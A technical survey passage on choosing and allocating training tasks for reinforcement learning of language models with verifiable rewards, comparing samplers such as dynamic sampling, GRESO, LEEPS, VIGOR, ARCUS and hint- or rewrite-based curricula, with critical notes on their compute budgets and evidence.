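FADE gained 1.8 to 2.9 points over each scheduler's own estimator, while results varied by at most 0.4 points across three random seeds. On a second small model, it gained 1.3 to 1.8 points.

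The compute budget behind these scores is unclear. Duncun and colleagues state a matched budget of 1.44 million rollouts, but their breakdown of 450 steps of 256 problems, with an average of 8 rollouts per problem, gives 0.92 million. Those steps also include only 115,200 visits, less than one pass over the 150,000 problems. The three epochs in the tracking test come from the replayed run, whose length is not reported; three full passes would take about 1,760 steps. In a run of 450 steps, most problems get one visit or none. Trackers that rely on a task's own history then have little data, so the comparison favours FADE more than a run with many repeat visits would.

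The PCL row is the closest to a test of FADE as a selector on its own. There, FADE replaces the value model entirely, and the run trains on the candidates with the highest U. It scored 37.9%, only 0.9 points above uniform sampling. The DAPO-Filter run, which ranks tasks by the same U but also discards and replaces zero-variance groups, scored 40.6%. The GVM run, which varies the number of rollouts per task, scored 45.5%. The usefulness of the same estimates therefore depended heavily on how the scheduler used them.

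## Choosing tasks and allocating attempts from a fixed pool

In a training step with 256 tasks and eight rollouts per task, the trainer draws the tasks from the pool, the policy generates 2,048 responses, the checker scores them, and GRPO updates the policy. A developer can intervene before the rollouts by choosing which tasks to attempt, during them by giving some tasks more attempts than others, or afterwards by choosing which groups enter the update. Filtering groups after the rollouts was the first of these methods because it needs no predictions. Most of the others are designed to get the same benefits with fewer rollouts.

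### Filtering after the rollouts

Dynamic sampling, the method from *DAPO*, works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of tasks at random from the pool.
2. Generate G rollouts for each task with the current policy and score them.
3. Add the mixed groups to a buffer and discard the others.
4. If the buffer holds fewer than N groups, return to step 1.
5. Compute the advantages and update the policy on the groups in the buffer.

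Adding dynamic sampling raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any of the report's techniques, but dynamic sampling was added last, so its effect without the others is unknown. According to the report, total training time hardly changed. The model needed fewer updates, and in a synchronized system some of the extra rollouts can run while the batch waits for its longest responses. The extra rollouts only fit into that wait while the hardware has spare capacity. Jiang and colleagues found that once the batch is large enough to fill the GPUs, generation time grows in proportion to the number of rollouts.

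*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* uses a stricter filter that accepts a group only if its observed pass rate is within a given range. The method takes the least-visited tasks first and runs rollouts asynchronously, starting new tasks until the batch is full. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for a 3-billion-parameter model with groups of 16.

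| Accepted pass rates | Average score |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3 |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |
| Above 0, including 1 | 24.9 |
| Below 1, including 0 | 24.2 |

The last two rows are puzzling because groups in which every attempt fails give GRPO no gradient, so discarding them should not make the model worse. One possible reason is that the training also rewarded format and language, so a group with identical accuracy could still have unequal rewards. Another is noise, since each AIME problem changes that benchmark's score by 3.3 points. Three extra AIME problems account for nearly all of the gain from the 0.1 to 0.9 band. The evidence for the 0.3 to 0.7 band is better, because its gains are spread over several benchmarks and it also raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 39.6 to 41.8.

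A narrow band discards many useful groups. With 16 rollouts, a group falls in the 0.4 to 0.6 band only if it has seven, eight or nine successes, and a task with a true pass rate of exactly 0.5 produces one of those counts just 55% of the time. In the experiments, training with this band beat plain GRPO's best result in fewer than half the updates, but filling the batches took so many rollouts that training could take longer overall.

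### Choosing before the rollouts

To avoid generating groups only to discard them, a selector has to predict which tasks will give mixed groups. GRESO predicts this with a simple rule based on each task's history. In *Act Only When It Pays*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model and found that over 90% of the tasks with zero variance in one epoch had also had zero variance in an earlier epoch. But about 20% of the tasks that had once had zero variance later gave mixed groups again, so permanently removing every zero-variance task would lose some useful ones.

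GRESO therefore skips such tasks at random. If a task's last z visits in a row all had zero variance, GRESO attempts it with probability

$$P(\text{attempt}) = e^{\,z}$$

where e is a base exploration probability between 0 and 1. With e = 0.5, a task has a one-half chance after one such visit and a one-eighth chance after three. Some of the attempted tasks still give zero variance, so GRESO filters these out and draws more tasks until the batch is full. Compared with dynamic sampling, it reached similar accuracy with rollouts up to 2.4 times faster and total training up to 2.0 times faster.

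*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (DEPO; Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small text model, a BERT encoder, on the policy's rollouts to predict the policy's average reward on each problem. For the first 100 steps, training runs without selection while the encoder learns. After that, DEPO attempts only problems with a predicted pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8. A ranking loss also penalizes the encoder when it fails to score a harder problem as clearly harder than an easier one, which discourages it from predicting the average for every problem. Because the encoder still predicts an average reward, it has the same weakness as PCL's value model on problems that look alike.

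On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 37.9 using 528 GPU hours and DEPO scored 39.4 using 530. The full DAPO recipe scored 39.8 using 905 hours. Replacing its dynamic sampling with DEPO's selection gave 40.3 in 530 hours. This is the fairest comparison of the two selection methods because the rest of the recipe stays the same. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DEPO's gain over GRPO ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 points across three datasets. The gain was smallest on the dataset with the most problems of suitable difficulty, where there is the least for selection to remove.

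A selector that relies on past results can keep returning to the tasks it already knows. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEEPS*, found that DPS kept its share of mixed groups high by repeatedly selecting a narrow part of the pool, while MoPPS covered more tasks but got fewer mixed groups, especially early on. LEEPS divides its candidates into two sets to balance these aims. The exploit set contains tasks whose latest group was mixed, and LEEPS samples them in proportion to p(1−p). The explore set contains untried tasks and those whose latest group had zero variance. LEEPS scores each of these by

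$$\frac{1 - 2\,|\hat p - 0.5|}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

where n is the number of earlier selections and p̂ is the average pass rate of similar tasks, with similarity measured by the model's internal representations. The square root makes repeatedly chosen tasks less attractive.

LEEPS divides each batch between exploit and explore tasks so that the expected proportion of mixed groups is close to a target such as 90%. Suppose 95% of recent exploit tasks and 40% of recent explore tasks gave mixed groups. To reach 90%, LEEPS would assign about 9% of the batch to exploration, or 23 of 256 tasks. If more of the explore tasks gave mixed groups, LEEPS would increase exploration's share.

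In runs by Liang and colleagues, LEEPS averaged 39.2 on six mathematics benchmarks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 37.0 for uniform GRPO, 38.0 for dynamic sampling and 38.2 for DPS. With a 7-billion-parameter model, LEEPS scored 47.5 and the next best method, DPS, scored 45.8. LEEPS used no more rollouts than uniform sampling.

### Giving some tasks more attempts

The trainer can also keep all the tasks it draws and divide the rollouts unevenly among them. VIP, from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, predicts pass rates from earlier rollouts on similar problems and then chooses the allocation that minimizes gradient noise. For RLOO, with n rollouts on a task, the modelled noise is proportional to

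$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n-1}$$

Total noise is smallest when each task's n−1 is proportional to √(p(1−p)), where n is the task's number of rollouts, kept within upper and lower limits, and p is its pass rate. For example, if two tasks with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.05 share 16 rollouts, the best whole-number split is 11 and 5, which reduces total noise by 13% compared with an even split.

The harder task gets fewer attempts even though it needs more to produce a success. At p = 0.05, five attempts all fail 77% of the time. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that a rollout's reward is uncorrelated with the size of its gradient. Under that assumption, the modelled quantity averages zero for every task, so the method minimizes noise regardless of how much signal a task provides.

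VIP raised average AIME 2024 accuracy in all 12 comparisons across three models, two algorithms and two rollout budgets. On AIME 2025, it raised accuracy in seven comparisons, lowered it in three and made no difference in two. VIP's computation added about 1% to training time.

GVM, from *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025), also allocates samples to reduce gradient variance, but the share it gives to hard problems depends on how many pilot samples it uses to plan the allocation. Training rewards were higher than the baseline method's with eight pilot samples per problem but lower with 32, probably because a larger pilot finds rare successes on hard problems, which then get more of the budget.

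Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *sGPO*, explicitly favour hard tasks by setting the group size to about 1/p, where p is the pass rate, so that each group contains one success on average. They measure pass rates once, by having the starting model attempt each problem eight times. They then discard problems solved more than 75% of the time, assign groups of two, four or eight to the rest, and train from easy to hard. They also mix 10% of the unsolved problems into every phase in case the model learns to solve them. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this took 8.9 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations each), including 1.6 for measuring pass rates, compared with 22.3 for DAPO at similar accuracy. Small groups and discarded problems both contribute to the saving, so the 1/p rule alone doesn't explain it.

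Jiang and colleagues' VIGOR needs no predictions, because it decides during the step which tasks deserve more attempts:

1. Make two attempts at every task in the batch.
2. Keep the half with the highest reward variance and make four more attempts at each.
3. Keep half of those and make eight more attempts at each.
4. Keep half again and make 16 more.

Half of the tasks end up with two attempts, a quarter with six, an eighth with 14 and an eighth with 30, for an average of eight. VIGOR can choose well from the first step, whereas GRESO and other history-based methods need earlier attempts at a task. This could matter a lot, because in Jiang and colleagues' runs on MATH, the first epoch produced about 80% of the total improvement for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

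However, the first cut relies on very little evidence. Two attempts at a task with a pass rate of 0.05 give one success and one failure less than 10% of the time. Most hard tasks therefore tie with those the policy always fails or always solves, and only some of the tied tasks fill the remaining places. Selecting tasks on their early attempts also biases their observed pass rates. If a task with a true pass rate of 0.9 is selected because its first two attempts gave one success and one failure, its expected observed pass rate after six attempts is only 0.77.

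### The cost of a full batch

Suppose a developer wants 256 mixed groups, with eight rollouts per task. The policy has a pass rate of 0.5 on 40% of the tasks and always solves or always fails the rest, so about 40% of uniformly drawn tasks give a mixed group. Dynamic sampling then has to attempt about 256/0.4 = 640 tasks, which takes 5,120 rollouts. If it can only draw tasks in batches of 256, it needs three batches, or 6,144 rollouts, and has about 51 mixed groups left over.

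| Method | Attempted tasks that give an accepted group | Tasks attempted | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling | 40% | 640 | 5,120 |
| Difficulty filter, 0.3 to 0.7 | 28% | 900 | 7,200 |
| GRESO | 58% | 441 | 3,530 |
| DEPO | 57% | 448 | 3,580 |
| LEEPS | 90% | 284 | 2,280 |
| ARCUS | 79% | 324 | 2,590 |
| VIP | 40% | 640 | 3,200 |
| VIGOR | 27% | 947 | 7,580 |

These figures come from different kinds of evidence. The shares for GRESO and for ARCUS, a newer sampler, come from a run by Okonkwo and colleagues. Dynamic sampling had a share of 41% in that run, close to the 40% here. The DEPO calculation uses Zhao and colleagues' finding that DEPO removes about half of the uninformative tasks, and optimistically assumes that it keeps all the useful ones. The 90% for LEEPS is the share it targets. The VIP calculation assumes that VIP's predictions are perfect and that it spends three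 rollouts on each hopeless task and eight on each useful one.

In one batch of 256 tasks, VIGOR produces only about 69 mixed groups, compared with 102 under uniform sampling, but its mixed groups are large and contain about 70% of all rollouts, compared with 40%. The table makes VIGOR seem to need a lot of compute because it lists the number of groups but not their size. VIGOR gets more precise gradients from fewer tasks. Whether that is better than smaller gradients from many tasks depends on how much the tasks differ, which rollout counts don't measure.

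### Savings in rollouts, updates and hours

Dynamic sampling looks much better when researchers compare methods after the same number of updates than after the same number of rollouts. In the example, a budget of 614,400 rollouts allows 300 uniform updates with 102 mixed groups each, or 120 dynamic-sampling updates with 256 each. Both produce about 30,720 mixed groups in total, so dynamic sampling gets no more of them per rollout, but it uses them in fewer, less noisy updates.

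In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, whether GRESO beats plain GRPO depends on whether the two are matched on updates or on rollouts. GRESO scored higher on all four models at equal updates, where it used about twice the rollouts, but lower on three of the four at equal rollouts. VIGOR beat plain GRPO by 0.5 to 1.3 points on all four models with both rollouts and updates equal. Every score comes from the method's best checkpoint, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

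Training time isn't proportional to the number of rollouts either, because it also includes updates and waiting. In Liang and colleagues' runs on the smaller model, dynamic sampling used 2.2 times as many rollouts as uniform sampling but took 1.5 times as long. On the larger model, it used 2.1 times as many rollouts but took 1.4 times as long. In Okonkwo and colleagues' run on a 7-billion-parameter model, 2.4 times as many rollouts took 2.1 times as long. A method that halves the number of rollouts will therefore usually save less than half the time. The exact saving depends on the hardware and the length of the responses.

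### The ARCUS sampler

ARCUS, by Okonkwo and colleagues, combines selection before the rollouts with filtering afterwards. It places each task on the arcsine scale, where GRPO's update is nearly even, and keeps an estimate of its position ψ together with a variance P. Each step with a batch of 256 runs as follows:

1. Move every task's estimate towards the easy end and increase its variance, because the policy has changed since the last visit.
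2. Score each task by how well its estimate matches a target difficulty, multiplied by its predicted chance of giving a mixed group.
3. Draw 320 tasks at random, favouring those with high scores.
4. Generate eight rollouts for each and use all the results, including zero-variance groups, to correct the estimates.
5. Update the policy with GRPO on up to 256 of the mixed groups, taking those with the highest scores.

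The first step uses the Rasch model's central assumption that a given gain in ability raises the log-odds of success equally on every task. On the arc, this moves tasks of medium difficulty most and leaves those at the very ends in place. ARCUS estimates the size of the shift from tasks it revisits, so its estimates for unvisited tasks, unlike those of MoPPS, follow the policy's general improvement.

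The correction is a Kalman filter, which weights old and new evidence by their precision:

$$\psi_{\text{new}} = \psi + \frac{P}{P+R}\,(z - \psi)$$

Here z is the position observed in the new group and R is its variance. Suppose a task's estimated pass rate is 0.5, so ψ = 0.79, with P = 0.05, and all eight new attempts succeed. ARCUS records this as an observation at the easy end, z = 1.57, with R = 1/16. The estimate moves to 1.13, a pass rate of 0.82, so a single perfect group is not enough for ARCUS to treat the task as mastered.

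The target starts at a pass rate of 0.5, then gradually moves to the hardest level at which the predicted share of mixed groups stays within three percentage points of the best available. It settled near 0.29 with groups of eight and near 0.18 with groups of 16, because larger groups are more likely to contain a rare success.

Okonkwo and colleagues compared the methods after 300 updates on a pool of about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks over three random seeds. KGPS is another Kalman filter, which works on log-odds.

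| Method | Rollouts relative to GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform GRPO | 1.00 | 34.8 | 44.1 | 46.3 |
| MoPPS | 1.00 | 35.7 | 45.0 | 47.3 |
| DPS | 1.00 | 36.2 | 45.4 | 47.7 |
| KGPS | 1.00 | 36.3 | 45.7 | 47.8 |
| GRESO | 1.71–1.97 | 35.8 | 45.2 | 47.3 |
| Dynamic sampling | 2.41–2.94 | 36.5 | 45.7 | 48.0 |
| ARCUS, no extra tasks | 1.00 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 48.5 |
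| ARCUS | 1.25 | 37.6 | 46.9 | 49.2 |

On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, dynamic sampling used 2.94 times as many rollouts as GRPO. ARCUS beat it by half a point with about a third of its rollouts, and by 1.1 points with 1.25 times GRPO's rollouts. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the version of ARCUS with extra tasks took 24.1 hours, compared with 41.6 for dynamic sampling and 19.8 for uniform GRPO. Its gains over GRPO were largest on hard benchmarks. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, dynamic sampling scored highest with all three models.

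The ablations on the 7-billion-parameter model did not show that any one component was decisive. Removing the predicted chance of a mixed group and tracking difficulty in log-odds each lowered the score by 1.0 points, and fixing the target at 0.5 lowered it by 0.6. The weakest of these versions still scored 45.9, slightly above dynamic sampling's 45.7. The arcsine scale therefore seems to help, but much of the lead must come from features that all the versions share.

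ARCUS also led on other models. It beat dynamic sampling by 1.1 points on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which writes long chains of reasoning, and by 0.8 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which failed every attempt at so many tasks that dynamic sampling needed 3.5 times as many rollouts as GRPO. With MATH as the training pool, the lead was 0.9 points. The ARCUS team ran all of these experiments, including those of the competing methods. Liang and colleagues likewise ran the comparison that their own method, LEEPS, won, and neither team tested the other's method.

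### What goes wrong when selection is greedy

A greedy selector always takes the tasks with the best scores. Adaptive tests avoid purely greedy selection because early ability estimates are unreliable and because greedy selection overuses a few items. These problems are worse in a training loop, where the estimates for every task are uncertain and the loop chooses hundreds of tasks from them before any new results arrive. An adaptive test uses items that are already calibrated, has only one unknown ability to estimate, and updates that estimate after each answer.

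Greedy selection tends to pick tasks whose pass-rate estimates are wrong. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 tasks with a true pass rate of 0.9 and 50 with a rate of 0.5, and the selector picks tasks with three to five successes in their latest group of eight attempts. It will pick about 38 of the easy tasks by luck, along with about 36 of the medium ones, so more than half of the selected tasks will be easy. The problem grows as the policy improves, because more tasks in the pool become easy.

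Outdated estimates add a bias in the same direction. In Okonkwo and colleagues' runs, MoPPS and KGPS drifted towards tasks with true pass rates of 0.75 to 0.8. ARCUS's shift towards the easy end kept its median near 0.5. Making ARCUS greedy, by always picking the highest-scoring tasks instead of drawing at random, lowered its average by 0.5 points.

Greedy selection is worst for hard tasks because their bad estimates rarely get corrected. After one group of eight failures, a greedy selector gives a task a low score and stops selecting it, even if the policy later learns the method needed to solve it. GRESO's rule never excludes a task completely, but with e = 0.5, a task that has failed on five visits in a row has only a 1 in 32 chance of being selected at each opportunity, so it is often never attempted again in a run of a few epochs.

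When training overuses some tasks, the policy may memorize their answers or stop practising the rest of the pool. LEEPS's penalty for repeated selection and the least-visited-first rule in online difficulty filtering both spread attempts across tasks, much as exposure control does in tests, where the risk is that overused questions leak. But a training loop may repeat tasks on purpose, since the policy seldom learns everything it can from a task in one update, whereas repeating a question in a test would mostly measure memory.

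None of the samplers described here reserves a share of the batch for each topic. If the policy masters algebra before geometry, a selector that targets medium difficulty will fill its batches with geometry, and its score doesn't measure whether performance on algebra declines. Fixed shares would keep algebra in the batches but would force the selector to include some less informative tasks, as content rules do in a test.

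Repetition becomes hard to avoid as fewer problems in the pool remain useful. Late in Xu and colleagues' run, roughly 2,400 problems were still useful, so a perfect selector with batches of 256 would use them all in nine or ten updates and then have to repeat them.

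## Changing tasks and grading criteria when the pool is solved

A selector can only find informative tasks that are already in the pool. If the policy solves every task 99% of the time, a group of eight rollouts is mixed, with both successes and failures, about 8% of the time whichever task the selector picks. Collecting 256 mixed groups then takes about 26,500 rollouts, compared with 2,048 when every group is mixed. If the policy always fails every task in the pool, no number of rollouts will produce a mixed group.

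Once the pool is solved, the developer has to change the tasks or how they are graded. Generators and rewriting can produce harder tasks, and hints can make impossible ones easier. For open-ended tasks such as fiction, new grading criteria can separate responses that the old criteria scored alike.

### Generators with a difficulty setting

A task generator is a program that writes new problems and checks the answers. For instance, a generator of sorting problems could draw random numbers, compute the right order, and use the length of the list as its difficulty setting. Its answers are correct as long as its code is correct, and the developer can raise the difficulty whenever the policy masters the current level.

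*RLVE* (2025) introduced RLVE-Gym, a suite of 400 hand-built environments that generate tasks and adapt their difficulty to the policy. Training a strong 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on all 400 raised its average over six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing the model's original reinforcement learning raised it by only 0.49 points with more than three times the compute. Because the two runs used different tasks, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from adapting the difficulty. Adding more environments also consistently improved general reasoning, which suggests that variety matters too.

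Zyphra used RLVE-Gym for one stage of training its ZAYA1-8B model. The right starting difficulty varied widely. Washbourne and colleagues report that the model could solve some environments at settings above 100 and others only rarely at 0. They therefore used item response theory to find a starting point for each environment. Their model of the pass rate p at setting d is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d-\mu)/s}}$$

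where μ is the setting at which the model succeeds half the time and s describes how gradually the pass rate falls as d rises. This is the usual response curve with the roles reversed, since ability stays fixed while difficulty varies. Solving for d gives the setting for any target pass rate:

$$d = \mu + s\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

In an environment with μ = 12 and s = 3, a target of 0.5 gives d = 12, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A target of 0.75 gives d = 12 − 3.3 = 8.7, and a target of 0.25 gives d = 12 + 3.3 = 15.3.

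At the start, μ and s are unknown. Zyphra estimated them by Thompson sampling, with the model's weights frozen:

1. Create a pool of candidate pairs (μ, s) with equal weights.
2. Draw one pair in proportion to its weight and compute the setting at which it predicts a pass rate of 0.5. Occasionally aim up to 0.25 higher or lower, to explore.
3. Generate a group of rollouts at that setting and count the successes.
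4. Multiply each pair's weight by the probability it gave to that count, then rescale the weights and return to step 2.

Suppose only two pairs are left, μ = 12 and μ = 18, both with s = 3 and equal weights. The procedure draws the first and tries d = 12, and 13 of 16 rollouts succeed. The expected pass rate was 0.5 under the first pair and 0.88 under the second, so the second now has 96% of the weight. The next group will probably run at d = 18.

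Washbourne and colleagues chose a pass rate of 0.5 because Fisher information is highest there. That is a sound reason for calibration, which aims to locate μ, but 0.5 may not be the best pass rate for training. In the same run, the MaxRL loss gives its largest average advantage at a pass rate near 0.17 for groups of 16.

During training, a simpler rule replaces the fitted curve. If more than 70% of a group's rollouts succeed, the environment's setting rises by one. If none succeed, it falls by one. Otherwise it stays the same. Groups generated at an earlier setting don't count, because they aren't evidence about the current one.

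This rule keeps pass rates in a broad band below 0.5 rather than at 0.5 itself, which is enough to avoid most zero-variance groups. With groups of 16, a setting rises after 12 or more successes, which happens in 63% of groups at a pass rate of 0.75 but only 4% at 0.5. It falls after 16 failures, which happens in 44% of groups at a pass rate of 0.05 but only 3% at 0.2. The setting therefore hardly moves between 0.2 and 0.5. Each environment got about 128 groups over the 400 steps of this stage, so its setting had time to adjust to the model.

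Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the model's score on AIME 2026 from 68.3% to 89.1%, but Washbourne and colleagues report no experiment that tests its stages separately or isolates the effect of this curriculum.

Two problems at the same setting can also differ in difficulty, so an average pass rate of 0.5 can come from a mix of easy and hard problems. Mahrooghi and colleagues found this weakness in predicted pass rates, and fitting the curve more precisely would not remove it.

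When the generator adjusts difficulty to keep the pass rate steady, the average reward stays flat even as the policy improves, and progress shows up in the difficulty settings instead.

### Hints that make hard tasks easier

Generators cover only problems that a program can write. When the policy never solves an existing problem, the trainer can reveal the beginning of a solution and let the policy finish it. The trainer can then adjust that problem's difficulty by changing the length of the hint.

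Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, built a method called SEELE on this idea. It assumes that difficulty falls in proportion to the share of the solution revealed, h. Under the three-parameter model, with the policy's ability held fixed, the pass rate is then

$$p(h) = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-k(h-h_0)}}$$

where c is the lowest pass rate, k is the steepness of the curve and h₀ is its midpoint. For a problem with c = 0, k = 10 and h₀ = 0.6, the policy almost never succeeds without a hint. It succeeds 12% of the time after seeing 40% of the solution, 50% of the time after seeing 60%, and 88% of the time after seeing 80%. A hint length that suits this problem could easily be useless or far too generous for another. In a check on 100 problems, with 100 rollouts at each hint length, the three-parameter curve was flexible enough to fit every pattern that appeared.

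SEELE finds the right length while it generates the rollouts for a training step. It divides 32 rollouts into four rounds of eight:

1. On the first visit to a problem, reveal all but the last step of the solution and make eight attempts.
2. Fit the curve to the pass rates seen so far and solve it for the hint length at which p = 0.5.
3. Make eight attempts with that hint, then repeat step 2 until all four rounds are complete.
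4. Update the policy on all 32 responses and save the last hint length for the next epoch.

The pass rate often missed the target in the first two rounds, but it was close to 50% by the third and fourth. All 32 responses share one baseline despite having different hints. If all eight attempts with the longest hint succeed and other rounds contain failures, those eight get positive advantages, even though the hint left the policy almost nothing to work out. These responses mostly add noise to the update.

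The case for a 50% target rests on a theorem. For one training step with a penalty of strength β on drifting from the old policy, Li and colleagues prove approximately that

$$\text{fall in loss} \le \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$$

The proof uses Fisher information differently from an adaptive test. Let F be the information that one response provides about the network's weights. The best step for a single problem reduces the loss by ∇pᵀF⁻¹∇p/(2β). The reward is an unbiased estimate of p with variance p(1−p), and by the Cramér–Rao bound no unbiased estimate has variance below ∇pᵀF⁻¹∇p. The reduction therefore cannot exceed p(1−p)/(2β).

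A policy that could adjust the probability of every response independently would reach this ceiling. A real network shares its weights across responses, so it may fall well short, by an amount that varies between problems. Like the bound of Jiang and colleagues, the theorem rules out learning at pass rates of 0 and 1 but does not establish that 0.5 is best. The theorem also applies to the problem with its hint, but the developer wants the policy to solve problems without hints.

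The experiments show how much the precise choice of hint length adds. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 24.2 |
| Shortest fixed hint | 24.0 |
| Three longer fixed hints | 31.5 to 31.7 |
| Random hint lengths | 32.1 |
| Lengths from a straight-line fit | 33.1 |
| Lengths from the item response curve (SEELE) | 34.2 |

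SEELE beats plain GRPO by 10 points, but random hint lengths alone gain 7.9. Choosing lengths with the item response curve adds the other 2.1 points and beats using a straight line by 1.1. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SEELE scored 59.0, compared with 55.7 for GRPO and 56.3 for the best competing method.

The setup favoured hints because the training set consisted of 22,000 problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve, which left plain GRPO little to learn from, and because the hints came from solutions by DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SEELE turns into ordinary GRPO when the policy is already strong on its training tasks. Hints therefore can't make rewards informative again once the policy has mastered the pool.

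SEELE needs a written solution to every problem. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *P2O*, instead search for general instructions that help the policy with hard problems. Their method, P²O, works in epochs:

1. Mark a problem as hard if at most one of six rollouts succeeds.
2. Show failed attempts to a language model, which proposes new instruction templates. Keep the ones that solve held-out hard problems.
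3. In the next epoch, add these templates to the hard problems and generate rollouts.
4. Train the policy to give the resulting responses to the original question, without the template. Skip any token whose probability changes too much when the template is removed.

One hard problem was to find the radius of the smallest sphere that can hold four spheres of radius 1. The policy put three spheres on a plane and the fourth on top, and got 1 + √2. It then received a template with an instruction to consider regular polyhedra and a ratio for the tetrahedron, and found the right answer, 1 + √6/2. Templates can thus contain mathematical facts as well as general advice.

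Training on the original question was essential. In an ablation with Qwen3-4B, P²O averaged 65.2 over six benchmarks and plain GRPO averaged 60.5. When the policy trained on the question with the template attached, it averaged 55.6, because it came to depend on instructions that were missing from the tests.

After the first epoch, the policy failed all six attempts at 559 hard problems without a template, but solved 202 of them at least once in six attempts with one. It would have solved some of these without a template if given more attempts, since a problem with a true pass rate of 0.1 has a 47% chance of at least one success in six new attempts. Lu and colleagues report no second set of attempts without templates, so the number of problems solved because of the templates is unknown. The hard label was also unreliable, because by the end of the epoch the policy solved the 1,980 problems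 marked as hard 48% of the time on average without any help.

Final accuracy is stronger evidence. Trained on about 5,000 problems from the DeepMath collection, Qwen3-4B scored 63.0 with P²O and 54.9 with GRPO using the same total number of rollouts. When the training problems came from DeepScaler, the scores were 64.7 and 56.4. But GRPO with fewer rollouts scored 60.5 in the DeepScaler runs, so results vary by several points for reasons other than the method.

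P²O also shows that help that raises the pass rate more can produce a weaker policy. Templates written by Kimi-K2, a stronger model, raised average accuracy on held-out hard problems to 24.4%, compared with 16.2% for templates written by the starting model. Yet the policy trained with Kimi-K2's templates finished at 57.9, while the one trained with the starting model's templates finished at 64.2. Lu and colleagues suggest that the stronger model's templates led to reasoning too different from the policy's own for it to learn from.

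### Rewriting old tasks and inventing new ones

Rewriting an easy problem can make it harder, which hints can't do. Test publishers use a similar method called automatic item generation, in which a specialist writes a question template and a program fills in different numbers, names or situations. The specialist separates the features that should change the difficulty from those that should change only the appearance, then tries out samples on test takers. The generators in RLVE-Gym work similarly. A language model can rewrite almost any question without a template, but then nothing guarantees that the new question makes sense or that its answer is right.

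Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, use item response theory to train such a rewriting model. They had 35 language models answer 2,000 questions from DeepMath and estimated each question's difficulty with the Rasch model. A small network then learned to judge from the text of two questions which was harder. The rewriting model, RIDE-8B, gets this reward for turning question q into q′:

$$R = \alpha\,[P(q' \text{ harder}) - P(q \text{ harder})] + \beta\,C$$

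The probabilities come from the small network. C is 1 if GPT-5-mini judges the rewrite correct and −1 if not, and α and β set the balance between difficulty and correctness.

The difficulty estimate means the team doesn't have to test every rewrite on 35 models, but GPT-5 judged only 42.5% of RIDE-8B's rewrites correct. For a smaller version of the model, the share was 45.0% with the correctness reward and 32.5% without it. The team therefore had to filter the rewrites with another model before using them for training.

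Wrong answer keys do more damage in training than in a test. Like a broken checker, a wrong key can make a solvable task look out of reach. If the policy sometimes makes the same mistake as the key, some attempts in a group are marked correct and others wrong. A selector that targets medium difficulty will then favour the task, and training will reward the mistake. The Rasch model can't flag such questions because it has no discrimination parameter.

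A published example shows how easily an answer key can be wrong. The original problem is to find how many times someone must pick ten marbles at a time from a bag of 100, with replacement, to have a 95% chance of seeing every marble. Its answer, 76, is right if each marble goes back before the next is drawn. If all ten go back together, the answer is 72. The rewritten problem specifies that all ten go back together, raises the target to 99%, and requires two approximations, which lead to the stated answer of 93. An exact calculation gives 88. The key is therefore right only for a solver who uses the required approximations, and prescribing them also leaves the solver less to work out.

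Validity is also a concern, because a question can become harder for reasons unrelated to mathematics. RIDE-8B sometimes adds steps or changes the constraints, but it also rephrases questions and inserts distracting details. The RIDE paper presents these rewrites as a test of robustness and states that its difficulty scale measures what is hard for models, not for people. As training tasks, such rewrites may teach a policy to ignore distractions without teaching it any new mathematics.

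The rewrites that remained after filtering by GPT-5 and human checks lowered scores on two competition benchmarks by an average of about 22% in relative terms. The strongest models lost little or nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same on the original and rewritten versions of both benchmarks, so a difficulty scale calibrated on 35 models may not identify tasks that challenge a stronger model.

The evidence that the rewrites help training is weak. Three small models improved by two or three questions on the 30-question AIME 2025 after training on about 10,000 rewritten questions. The baseline was the same models before training, so training on the original questions might have helped as much.

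Running the code can determine the right answer to a programming task. Washbourne and colleagues turn each competition problem into several new tasks. The policy may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or find an input on which a faulty solution fails. A problem the policy can already solve may still yield useful tasks of these other kinds.

Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, lets the model invent the programs as well. The same model proposes and solves the tasks. To propose a task, it writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter computes the output and rejects programs that crash or give inconsistent results. The model's reward for proposing the task depends on m, its average success over several attempts to solve it. The reward is zero if all attempts fail or all succeed, and 1 − m otherwise.

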